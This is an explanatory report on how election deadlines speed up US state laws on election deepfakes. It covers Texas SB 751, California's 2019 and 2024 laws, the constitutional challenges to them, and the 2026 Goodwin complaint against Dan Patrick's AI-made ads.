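# Election Deadlines and Fast AI Lawmaking: Rules on Synthetic Media Passed Before Elections

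## How an election date speeds up a law, and the legal terms needed

Election deepfake laws are rules on the use of synthetic media in campaigns. Synthetic media means images, audio or video that software, including AI, has generated or substantially altered. An election deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a candidate or official saying or doing something they did not say or do. Texas and California passed the first US election deepfake laws in 2019. By June 2026, 31 states had such a law, and South Korea, Singapore and Brazil also had rules. Legislators passed many of these laws in election years, a few within weeks of the vote, and US courts have since blocked several.

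*How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, places political deepfakes among the first AI questions that state lawmakers took up. That early start gives the subject wider interest, and it led legislators to write a large set of AI laws under deadline.

### An election as a deadline

A forcing function is a fixed outside date or event that makes a body make a decision it would otherwise delay. Legislatures set most of their own deadlines and can move them. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) records that Arizona extended its adjournment deadline that year and that Maine moved its closing day from April 15 to April 29. Federal statute fixes the date of a federal general election, so no state legislature can move it.

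Lawmakers also have a personal stake in deepfake bills, because they could be targeted by deepfakes when they run for reelection. In 2026, 88 of the 99 state legislative chambers had seats on the ballot, according to the legislative software company Quorum. At NCSL's annual meeting in August 2024, a speaker polled a room of several hundred lawmakers and policy people on whether AI threatened elections in their states. KBIA's *State lawmakers eye promise, pitfalls of AI ahead of November elections* (2024) reports that 80% of those who answered thought it did, and nearly 90% thought their state's laws were inadequate. A live poll of one audience is weak evidence about legislators in general, but it gives some idea of the mood three months before a presidential election.

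A rule on campaign deepfakes that takes effect the day after an election does nothing for that election, whereas a tax rule that starts a month late still collects tax for the other eleven months. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for deepfake laws, argues in its *Tracker* for acting beforehand because someone could release a fake days or hours before the polls open, with "no time to debunk it". Massachusetts acted too late for the 2024 presidential election. Its first law on the subject dates from November 20, 2024, fifteen days after the vote, and the relevant section expired on February 1, 2025.

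An approaching election does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. The Massachusetts House passed two new bills almost unanimously in February 2026. In late August, Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, reported that both were still in the Senate, although a rival's Instagram ad had already used an AI clone of the governor's voice. In Iowa and Missouri, bills passed one chamber in 2026 and failed in the other. The pressure drops once it is too late to pass a law before the election. Rikard-Bell (2026), in *It’s too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out*, reported in August that Utah legislators who wanted further rules were looking to the 2027 session.

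### Counting back from November 3, 2026

Many of these laws apply only in a pre-election window, a set number of days before a vote. For the US midterms of November 3, 2026, a 120-day window opened on July 6, a 90-day window on August 5, a 60-day window on September 4 and a 30-day window on October 4. Ninety days is the most common length, so in most states with a window, it opened on August 5.

Of the 46 states that held a regular legislative session in 2026, 31 had adjourned by the end of May. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no regular session that year, so 2025 was their last regular session in which to pass laws for the midterms. Quorum notes that sessions also tend to be shorter in election years because incumbents want to return to their districts and campaign.

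A governor's signature does not usually put a law into force at once. Each state has a default effective date for bills that do not set their own, and MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* lists them all. Some states use a fixed day such as July 1, others count from adjournment or from signature, and three leave the matter to the text of each bill. Set against a 90-day window, the defaults produce very different results:

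| State | Regular session ended | Default effective date | Against a window opening August 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | April 15 | July 15, 2026 | three weeks before |
| Colorado | May 13 | August 12, 2026 | one week after |
| Missouri | May 15 | August 28, 2026 | 23 days after |
| Connecticut | May 6 | October 1, 2026 | eight weeks after |
| Oregon | March 6 | January 1, 2027 | after the election |
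| California | August 31 | January 1, 2027 | after the election |

In a state where ordinary bills take effect 90 days after adjournment, the legislature therefore has to adjourn by about May 7, six months before the vote, for a bill to cover the whole window. Most legislatures convene in January, so the sponsor has roughly four months to get the bill through both chambers.

An urgency clause, which many states call an emergency clause, lets a law take effect as soon as it is signed, but a bill with one usually needs more votes to pass. The *California Constitution* requires an urgency statute to be necessary for the immediate preservation of "the public peace, health, or safety". The bill must set out the facts that make it necessary, and two thirds of the members of each house must vote for it. Kentucky's threshold is lower. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Normal Effective Dates* (2026)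 quotes a constitutional rule that requires a majority of the members elected to each house, provided the journals of both houses record the reasons.

California's AB 2839, one of three election deepfake laws the state made in 2024, took effect before that year's general election because it had an urgency clause. In early July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) still listed the bill as "Urgency: No". The final text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), contained the clause, and the governor signed it on September 17. In a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2024), the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Pellerin, explained that there were "fewer than 50 days until the general election". Under the ordinary rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the law would have started on January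 1, 2025, eight weeks after the election, as its two companion laws did.

An urgency clause removes the waiting period before a law takes effect. That period gives campaigns and broadcasters time to learn the new rule, and in Arkansas and Colorado citizens use it to gather signatures for a referendum on the law. It also gives opponents time to go to court before anyone faces a penalty, whereas without it the lawsuit runs during the campaign.

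### How many laws, and of what kind

Public Citizen's list gives the month in which each bill passed or failed. With each state entered once, under its first law, the list to June 15, 2026 comes out like this:

| Year of first law | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas | 2 |
| 2020–2022 | none | 0 |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 3 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 16 |
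| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 7 |
| 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 5 |

The surge in 2024 is what we would expect if election deadlines push legislatures to act. Three of the seven states from 2025 also have no regular session in 2026, so 2025 was their last regular session before the midterms. But election dates alone can't explain the pattern. No new states passed laws ahead of the 2020 or 2022 elections, apart from the two laws of 2019, which the 2020 election may have influenced. By 2024, the technology had become cheap and convincing. An approaching election seems to speed up a legislature mainly when it is already worried.

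The usual figure is NCSL's June 2026 count of 31 states, which is lower than the table's total of 33. According to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of those states had disclosure laws, which allow an election deepfake if it carries a prescribed label. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, had prohibition laws, which ban certain election deepfakes even with a label.

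The 31 states include some whose laws courts have blocked. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports NCSL's figures as 29 states with laws in effect plus two, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had permanently stopped the state from enforcing. The 29 slightly overstates the number of laws in effect because it includes Montana, where a court also blocked the state's law in 2026. It also excludes California, although the state's AB 2355, a separate labelling law for political committees, was not a target of the lawsuits that overturned its two companion laws.

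Other trackers count these laws differently. *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, a political reference site, counted 33 states in July 2026, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws were no longer in effect. MultiState, like NCSL, counts 31 states but classifies Oregon as a prohibition state, bringing that group to four. The differences are small, and every count shows far more labeling requirements than bans. This was already true in November 2024, when the R Street Institute, a think tank, classified 18 of the 20 existing state laws as disclosure laws.

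### The parts of a typical statute

Nearly all of these laws have the same handful of working parts, and most disputes about them concern one part or another.

A law must first define the content it covers. Many statutes use the phrase "materially deceptive media", with a definition that varies from state to state. Commonly, the fake must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would take it for real. Kuckuk (2025), in *Deepfakes in Elections*, told Utah legislators on NCSL's behalf that some definitions name particular technologies and some do not mention AI at all. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that a narrow definition lets a bad actor switch tools and tell the same lie, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. They would prefer that legislators define the deception rather than the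 tool. Content definitions can also leave out whole classes of candidates. Louisiana's law of June 2026 requires a warning on certain ads that falsely depict state and local candidates, but not on a fabricated video of someone running for Congress.

The next term is the state of mind that the state or the plaintiff must prove. The most demanding standard requires that the person who spread the fake intended to deceive. A less demanding one is recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk that the material is false. Some states require even less and penalize distributors who should have known it was false. Maryland's law of May 2026 requires that the person act knowingly or recklessly, intend something such as influencing a voting decision, and cause or intend harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition.

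The period before an election when these laws apply can be as short as 30 days, as in Texas. Colorado's law covers the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election, while Maryland's ban applies all year. A shorter period restricts less speech, which makes the law easier to defend in court, but it doesn't cover fakes published earlier.

Exemptions usually cover satire and parody, news organisations reporting on a fake, and the online platforms that host it. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that in most states the candidate shown in a fake can sue to have it taken down. Maryland leaves enforcement to the state alone, while California let anyone sue.

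Penalties range from small civil fines to prison. Colorado bases the fine on what the sponsor spent promoting the fake. In Louisiana, a person who omits a required warning and is found to have damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters faces a fine of up to $2,000 and up to two years in prison. Maryland's maximum is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.

### The legal tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. States can usually show a compelling interest in regulating election deepfakes. In a typical example, the first California ruling accepted that the state had a compelling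 interest in protecting elections but found the law too loosely tailored to that interest, according to Kuckuk's summary. Challengers therefore try to identify a less restrictive measure that would have worked, such as a label or a narrower definition.

Courts often apply an easier test to label requirements. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld required disclaimers on election ads because they bore a substantial relation to an important government interest in telling voters who was speaking. It is harder to say whether a label required only on deceptive content deserves the same leniency, since an official first has to decide what is deceptive.

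The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Four justices held that falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment. They said the government may punish fraud, perjury and defamation because those lies do some further legal harm. They added that a public database of medal winners would have been enough to expose Alvarez. Two more justices applied a less strict test and reached the same result. They wrote that a lie in a political campaign is more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution could itself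 swing the vote.

Both sides in the deepfake cases can cite *Alvarez*. A state can argue that Alvarez's boast had no particular victim, whereas a deepfake shows a real person saying things they never said, which is close to defamation. It can also argue that a correction may come too late in the last days of a campaign. Challengers reply that defamation law already exists and has demanding standards of proof, while many of the new statutes punish deception without requiring proof that it harmed anyone. The challengers have the stronger argument wherever a statute covers fakes that harm nobody.

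Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts are stricter about vagueness in laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure what is illegal will keep quiet. Maryland's statute requires harm to a voter but does not define harm, which leaves it open to a vagueness challenge.

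Challengers must also choose how much of a law to attack. In a facial challenge, they ask the court to strike down the law for everyone, and in a speech case they must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. In an as-applied challenge, they ask the court only to stop the state from enforcing the law against them. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* reproduces an order on California's AB 2655 whose wording shows the difference, since it bars the state from enforcing the law against two companies, X Corp. and Rumble.

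A plaintiff must first have standing, meaning a real injury or a credible threat of one, but need not wait to be prosecuted. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a case about an Ohio ban on false campaign statements, the Supreme Court let an advocacy group sue in advance because it planned to make statements of the kind the law covered and had good reason to fear enforcement. If someone has no such plans, or the statute plainly does not cover their work, a court can dismiss the case for lack of standing without considering the First Amendment claim.

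A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops enforcement of a law while the case is decided. The judge considers whether the challenger will probably win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether fairness and the public interest favor an order. Courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so the decision in speech cases tends to depend on whether the challenger will probably win. When a law targets an upcoming election, the preliminary order is often the only one issued early enough to affect that election. A federal judge blocked most of California's AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, about five weeks before the vote. The permanent order came on August 29, 2025, almost ten months after the vote, and the state appealed.

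The last term is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a judge can use Section 230 to set aside a state's requirements for platforms without deciding a free-speech question, as happened with AB 2655. The statute does not protect the person who made and posted the fake. This is one reason most states aim their laws at campaigns and creators and exempt the sites where voters see the material.

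## Texas and California, 2019: the first election deepfake laws

Texas and California passed their laws in 2019 with the 2020 presidential election in mind. The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2019 was its last regular session before that election. State Senator Bryan Hughes filed SB 751 on February 11. According to LegiScan's *TX SB751* (2019), a log of the bill's progress, the Senate passed it on April 17, the House passed it on May 22, and the governor signed it on June 14. It took effect on September 1, fourteen months before the election.

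Few people opposed the bill. The House took it up on a calendar for local and uncontested business, and three members voted no. Hughes had considered the First Amendment. In his statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), he acknowledged that a complete ban on the technology would probably be unconstitutional and proposed a rule limited to elections instead.

### California and the slowed-down Pelosi video

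In May 2019, a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, spread on Facebook. Someone had slowed down a recording of a speech, an edit that needed no AI, so that she seemed drunk. Facebook refused to take the clip down, the San Francisco Chronicle (2019) reported. On June 24, Marc Berman, who chaired the California Assembly's elections committee, announced a bill against such material in a statement that cited the clip (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2019). Berman also pointed to a fake video of Barack Obama, made by BuzzFeed and the filmmaker Jordan Peele as a warning. He told Local News Matters that it had shown how useful the technology would be to anyone trying to influence an election. The Texas law had cleared the state Senate in April, before the Pelosi clip spread, so the clip can't explain that law.

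Berman used an existing bill, AB 730, for the deepfake rule. As introduced on February 19, it would have kept the details of young people who pre-register to vote confidential, and the Assembly passed it 76 to 0 in May. In June, Berman had the Senate replace that text with the deepfake rule. Two Senate committees considered the new version in July, and senators amended it again in August and on September 10. The Assembly's elections committee first took up the deepfake text on September 13. LegiScan's *CA AB730* (2019) shows that the Senate passed the bill that day by 29 votes to 7, and the Assembly agreed by 67 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 3, 101 days after Berman's announcement.

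The bill had no urgency clause, so it took effect on January 1, 2020. The first 60-day window began two days later, on January 3, because California's presidential primary was on March 3.

Berman said AB 730 would cover crude edits like the Pelosi clip, and its definition does. But the clip appeared about nine months before the next primary, outside the law's 60-day window. The law also does not change Section 230, so it would have given Pelosi no new way to make Facebook remove the video.

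### The two texts side by side

The enacted versions, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) and California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), differ on nearly every working part.

| | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A video that appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur | A manipulated image, audio or video of a candidate that a reasonable person would take for authentic, and that leaves a fundamentally different impression from the original |
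| State of mind | Made to deceive, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Actual malice, with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter |
| Window | 30 days | 60 days |
| Label | No exception | Lawful with the words "This [image, video or audio] has been manipulated" |
| Exemptions | None | Satire and parody; news reports that flag the doubt; stations paid to air the material |
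| Who can act | Prosecutors | The candidate shown |
| Consequence | A misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Court order, damages, possibly legal fees |
| Expiry | None | January 1, 2023, later extended |

Actual malice is a term from defamation law. It means knowing that something is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

The Texas definition covers only video, so it excludes a cloned voice in a robocall or a faked photograph on a mailer. Real footage with a cloned voice laid over it is a harder case, because the statute requires the person to appear to be "performing an action". Hughes's statement of intent describes people made to say things as well as do them, and a court would probably count speaking as an action, but a defendant could argue that it isn't.

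The Texas offense also requires the same person to create the video and cause its publication, so somebody who passes on a stranger's fake commits no offense under this provision. A campaign that orders a video from an outside firm could at least try to argue that it did not create the video.

The Texas Senate's version of the bill covered only videos made with artificial intelligence, but a House committee removed that condition, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The law therefore applies regardless of which tool the maker used, an approach Powers Gardner and Cleland recommended to legislators seven years later.

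California's AB 730 covers more media but replaced a law that was broader in other ways. The Truth in Political Advertising Act of 1998 covered photographs in which someone had pasted in a candidate's image or pasted another person's image beside a candidate. It responded to a 1997 Illinois brochure in which a candidate put his own face on someone else's body at a bill signing. The 1998 Act applied all year, and any registered voter could ask a court to stop a violation. Under AB 730, a doctored photograph is a violation only in the last 60 days before an election, and only the candidate in the picture can sue.

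AB 730 covers fakes meant to deceive people into voting *for* a candidate as well as against one. Under that last restriction, if a campaign faked a flattering video of its own candidate, only that candidate, who would benefit from the video, could sue.

### What critics predicted in 2019

The Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730 (Berman)* (2019) is the fullest record of the argument. Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, wrote in support of the bill that deepfakes add nothing to public debate, and that the bill used the same standard of fault the Supreme Court accepts in defamation cases brought by public figures. His argument is a good answer for fakes that damage someone's reputation, but it doesn't cover flattering fakes, because they defame nobody.

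AB 730 moves lawsuits brought under it up a court's calendar but sets no deadline for a ruling. The California News Publishers Association objected to this, citing the sequel to the *Driehaus* case, in which a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016, partly because nothing guaranteed a decision before election day. The association argued that large damages paid after the vote do not make the election fairer. A wider coalition that included the ACLU of California saw a worse possibility: a candidate caught on a genuine recording could sue over it, knowing no court would rule in time, and use the lawsuit to suggest the recording was fake.

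Broadcasters and publishers had a more practical worry, that distributors would have to police material without first-hand knowledge of whether it was real. They raised it alongside civil-liberties groups in a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Senate Floor Alert AB 730 (Berman)* (2019). The final text largely addresses this concern by exempting stations paid to run a fake and news outlets that warn their audience. By September 13, the committee listed the ACLU, the cable operators, the publishers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as opponents of earlier versions only. The coalition had also pointed out that, because federal law overrides state rules, the bill could not apply to fakes shared on social media or to many political ads on television, where voters were most likely to see a deepfake.

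### One renewal, no known cases, and three failed updates

AB 730's sunset clause would have ended the law on January 1, 2023, and brought back the 1998 photograph rule. Berman also carried the extension, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022), which Newsom signed on September 29, about three months before the expiry date. The California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) gives AB 730's new end date as January 1, 2027, eight weeks after the 2026 midterms.

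Texas seems to have prosecuted nobody under SB 751 between 2020 and 2025, and no court seems to have issued a judgment under AB 730. The laws may have deterred people, but it is at least as likely that there was little to deter in the early years, when making a convincing fake still took some skill. Without cases, courts had no chance to settle what the laws mean. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the lawsuits that overturned two of California's 2024 laws did not extend to AB 730, which seems to have been used too little to give anyone much reason to challenge it.

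In 2025, Texas legislators tried to revise or add to SB 751. Former House Speaker Dade Phelan's HB 366 would have required disclaimers on political ads that use AI. It passed the House, although some members feared that its penalties would infringe political speech. The Senate, where Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick presided, never assigned it to a committee, according to the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn*. Patrick and Phelan were already at odds over the impeachment of Attorney General Ken Paxton, so the bill's failure may be weak evidence of what senators thought of it.

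Two other bills would have deleted the 30-day window. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* proposed only that change. SB 893 would also have covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deepfake, closing the gap for campaigns that hire a vendor. Shelley, in *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 893*, supported the bill as a broadening of the 2019 law. FIRE, a free-speech organization, warned that the new Texas proposals could make a criminal of someone like Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress who used an AI-generated voice because illness had weakened her own. SB 893's draft required an intent to deceive, which seems to rule out that example.

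FIRE had a better argument based on a Texas appeals court decision. Texas had made it a crime to pretend that a campaign message came from someone else, and the court struck down this "True Source" offense as an overly broad restriction on core political speech. SB 751 added its own offense to the same section of the Election Code, 255.004, and both offenses require intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Anyone charged under SB 751 would probably cite the ruling.

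Neither change to the window became law. The 30 days were still in the statute when a candidate finally tried to use it.

### The Goodwin complaint, September 2026

Over Labor Day weekend in 2026, Patrick, a Republican running for reelection, posted an AI-made ad that mocked three Democrats. It showed his opponent, State Representative Vikki Goodwin, at a University of Texas football game, proposing a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge". The crowd chanted "Texas", but the fake Goodwin wanted them to chant "taxes". A fake Gina Hinojosa, the candidate for governor, demanded that Texas Tech fans get permits for their finger guns. A fake James Talarico, who was running for the US Senate, ate tofu at a Texas A&M game.

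The San Antonio Current described the ad in detail and said that no laws regulated AI in political ads, although SB 751 had been in force for seven years. At the time, Goodwin raised a different objection, saying that Democratic colleagues had alerted the University of Texas that Patrick was using its brand without written consent.

On Saturday, September 19, Goodwin filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office. Leggio (2026) reports in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* that the complaint concerned two ads and came with a sworn affidavit that Goodwin had not said or done the things shown. The affidavit accused Patrick of posting the video to deceive Texans, injure a candidate or influence the result. The posts were still up that day but were gone from Patrick's X account the next day.

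September 19 was 45 days before the election, which looks fatal to a complaint under a 30-day law. Goodwin's answer, as Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, explains it, was that the 30 days should run back from the start of early voting. In-person early voting began on October 19. Goodwin also pointed out that mail ballots were about to go out, and federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election. The choice of starting point changes the result:

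| Count back 30 days from | Window opens | Ad's debut, September 5–7 | Ad still online, September 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election day, November 3 | October 4 | Outside | Outside |
| In-person early voting, October 19 | September 19 | Outside | Inside, on the first day |
| First overseas ballots, September 19 | August 20 | Inside | Inside |

Goodwin therefore filed on the day the window opened, as she read the law. Even on that reading, the football ad had first appeared about two weeks before the window opened. For the law to cover the ad, a prosecutor would have to show that leaving a video online counts as causing it to be published or distributed on each day it stays up.

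The statute bans publication "within 30 days of an election" without defining the phrase. Patrick's reading is stronger, because most people would take "an election" to mean election day, and courts generally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favor of the accused. Goodwin's reading suits the law's purpose, since a correction on November 1 doesn't help someone who voted on October 20. But it has no obvious limit, because the overseas ballots would push the window back into August. California's 60 days, counted from election day, would have begun on September 4 and covered the ad from the start.

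Allen Blakemore, a spokesman for Patrick, also defended the material as "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and argued that no reasonable person could see it differently. California's test is how a reasonable viewer would react, but the Texas statute has no parody exemption and depends only on whether the maker intended to deceive. Still, a happiness tax and a permit for finger guns are good evidence that the maker was joking, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive beyond a reasonable doubt despite that evidence.

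Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, said the removal looked like "an admission of guilt", but it could as easily have been caution, with October 4 two weeks away. The complaint may well have got the ads taken down within a day, though SB 751 gives a candidate no power to demand removal. By then the ads had been up for about two weeks.

By early December, no charge against Patrick had become public. Goodwin won the election on November 3, and Patrick conceded that night (Vasquez, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin defeats Dan Patrick in Texas lieutenant governor race*). The race had tightened in its final weeks, and Serrano (2026) notes in *Vikki Goodwin ousts longtime Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick* that Patrick named his opponent and ran attack ads in a way he hadn't in earlier contests. Nothing suggests that the deepfakes or the complaint decided the race. When the legislature returns in January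 2027, Goodwin will preside over the Senate, where HB 366 stalled.

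## California, 2024: three laws signed seven weeks before a presidential election

On September 17, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on AI in campaigns. They went much further than the state's 2019 law, AB 730, which let only the candidate shown in a fake sue. AB 2839 let almost anyone who saw certain election deepfakes sue the people who spread them. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such material, and AB 2355 required political committees to label ads made with AI. Within a year, a federal judge had ruled against AB 2839 and AB 2655.

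### What the three laws required

AB 2839 barred any person or organisation from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" in an ad, or in almost any other public message about a candidate, a ballot measure or voting. The Legislature defined that content as digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates, elected officials, elections officials, and voting equipment such as machines and ballots. A fake of a candidate was illegal if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and a fake of an elections official or voting equipment was illegal if it was likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the result.

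AB 2839 also required the distributor to act with malice, which meant knowing that the content was false or being reckless about whether it was, as under AB 730. That protects someone who shares a fake by honest mistake, but not parodists, who know that the candidate never said the words. AB 730 had also required an intent to injure or deceive, which most parodists lack, but AB 2839 did not.

Outside news coverage, a label made a fake of a candidate lawful only if the candidate had made it or it was satire or parody. A parody video had to display the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text in the video. If the video had no other text, the label only had to be readable, but a parody that copied the giant lettering of a campaign ad had to show all eleven words at that size.

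Elections officials, any candidate or committee in the election, and anyone who saw or heard an unlawful fake could sue for damages or a court order. Plaintiffs had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil suits require. The loser of a suit for damages paid the winner's legal fees, which might have discouraged weak claims, but in a suit for a court order the statute awarded fees only to a winning plaintiff.

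AB 2655 regulated online platforms, which AB 2839 did not make liable for their users' posts. It covered sites, apps and search engines with at least a million users in California over the previous year. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for several of the law's challengers, describes the platforms' duties. A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report a fake and had to answer each report within 36 hours. If it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the reported content met the statutory definition, it had 72 hours to take the content down. It also had to find and remove copies. Some other fakes, including those posted before the removal window opened, needed only a label.

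AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, so YouTube would have had no duty to remove an unlabelled parody. Under the other law, however, any viewer could have sued the person who made it.

AB 2355, the most modest of the three laws, requires committees to disclose when AI has generated or substantially altered an ad. In legal terms, a committee is a person or group that raises or spends money on campaigns. The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, enforces the rule.

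| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 | AB 2355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone who knowingly distributed covered content | Platforms with at least 1 million California users | Political committees |
| Main duty | Do not distribute; label parodies and candidates' fakes of themselves | Take reports; remove or label within 72 hours | Label AI-made ads |
| Window | 120 days before an election; up to 60 days after it for elections officials and equipment | Removal from 120 days before, labels from six months before; up to 60 days after for some content | None |
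| Who could enforce | Anyone who saw or heard the fake, candidates, committees, elections officials | Candidates and officials who had reported the content; state and local government lawyers | The campaign-finance regulator |
| Start date | September 17, 2024 | January 1, 2025 | January 1, 2025 |

### The Harris video and the last weeks of the bill

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It combined real footage of Harris, then vice president and running for president, with AI-cloned audio of her calling herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it the same day in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that such a video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On September 17,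 he announced on X that the bill was now law and that it made the video illegal in California. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) cites these posts to argue that the video prompted the law.

The dates support only part of that argument. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin had introduced AB 2839 more than five months before the video appeared. A March fact sheet from her office already described a ban with a 120-day window, aimed at mailers, robocalls and TV ads (Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, 2024). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Assembly voted on the bill on May 22 (*Passed Assembly Bill amending Section 35 of the Code of Civil Procedure*), and final adoption followed on August 29.

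| Date in 2024 | Event | Days to the election |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Pellerin introduces AB 2839 | 264 |
| May 22 | The Assembly passes it | 167 |
| July 2 | A Senate committee considers it, still without an urgency clause | 126 |
| July 8 | The 120-day window for November 5 opens | 120 |
| July 26 | Kohls posts the Harris video | 102 |
| July 28 | Newsom calls for such videos to be illegal | 100 |
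| August 29 | The legislature gives final approval | 68 |
| September 17 | Newsom signs; Kohls sues | 49 |
| October 2 | A judge blocks most of the law | 34 |

Two important provisions changed late. The legislature added the urgency clause after July 2. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, the Senate also removed an outright exemption for satire and parody after Newsom's July post. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the firm that represents Kohls, alleges on its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that legislators made this change in coordination with Newsom's office. So the video may well explain the parody label, which became one of the law's biggest problems in court, but it can't explain the ban itself.

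When Newsom signed AB 2839, 71 days of its 120-day window had passed. The law applied for 15 days before the injunction.

Even in that short period, the law affected what some people posted. Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer with a political blog, found the Harris video through Newsom's September 17 post and wanted to share it but did not, later telling the court that AB 2839 was the reason. Rickert also held back AI-generated images of Donald Trump running from the police, citing the state's new law.

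### The October 2024 injunction

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in Sacramento, decided his request for a preliminary injunction without a hearing. The state did not dispute Kohls's standing, so Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) deals mainly with free speech.

California argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing lies that cause tangible harm, which the Supreme Court had left open to regulation in *Alvarez*, a case on false claims about military medals. Mendez disagreed, because the law required only that content be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and because a candidate's "electoral prospects" are much broader than the reputation that defamation law protects. He read *Alvarez* as referring to harms that existing law already recognised, such as invasion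 of privacy or impersonating a government officer, and not to damage to the integrity of an election.

Two parts of this reasoning are weaker than the rest. As an example of the law's reach, Mendez suggested that it might cover AI-generated estimates of voter turnout. But the provisions on public confidence applied to fakes that portray officials or voting equipment, and an estimate portrays neither. Mendez also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That case does protect criticism of government as an institution, but it also allows a public official to win damages for a defamatory falsehood made knowingly or recklessly. A fabricated confession by a named candidate looks more like such a falsehood.

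AB 2839 singled out speech about elections and distinguished between true and false content, so Mendez applied strict scrutiny. He found that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but could protect it in less restrictive ways. Opponents of a fake could answer it publicly, and people whose reputations suffered could sue under existing defamation, privacy and copyright laws. Mendez added that labelling rules might be constitutional if legislators drafted them narrowly enough.

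The parody label did not meet that condition. Kohls's complaint showed that the label would have covered the whole frame of the Harris video. Mendez treated the requirement as compelled speech, meaning that the state was forcing Kohls to deliver an unwanted message. California asked for the more lenient test that courts use for campaign disclosures. Mendez replied that the label would fail that test too, because a notice that fills the screen obscures the joke.

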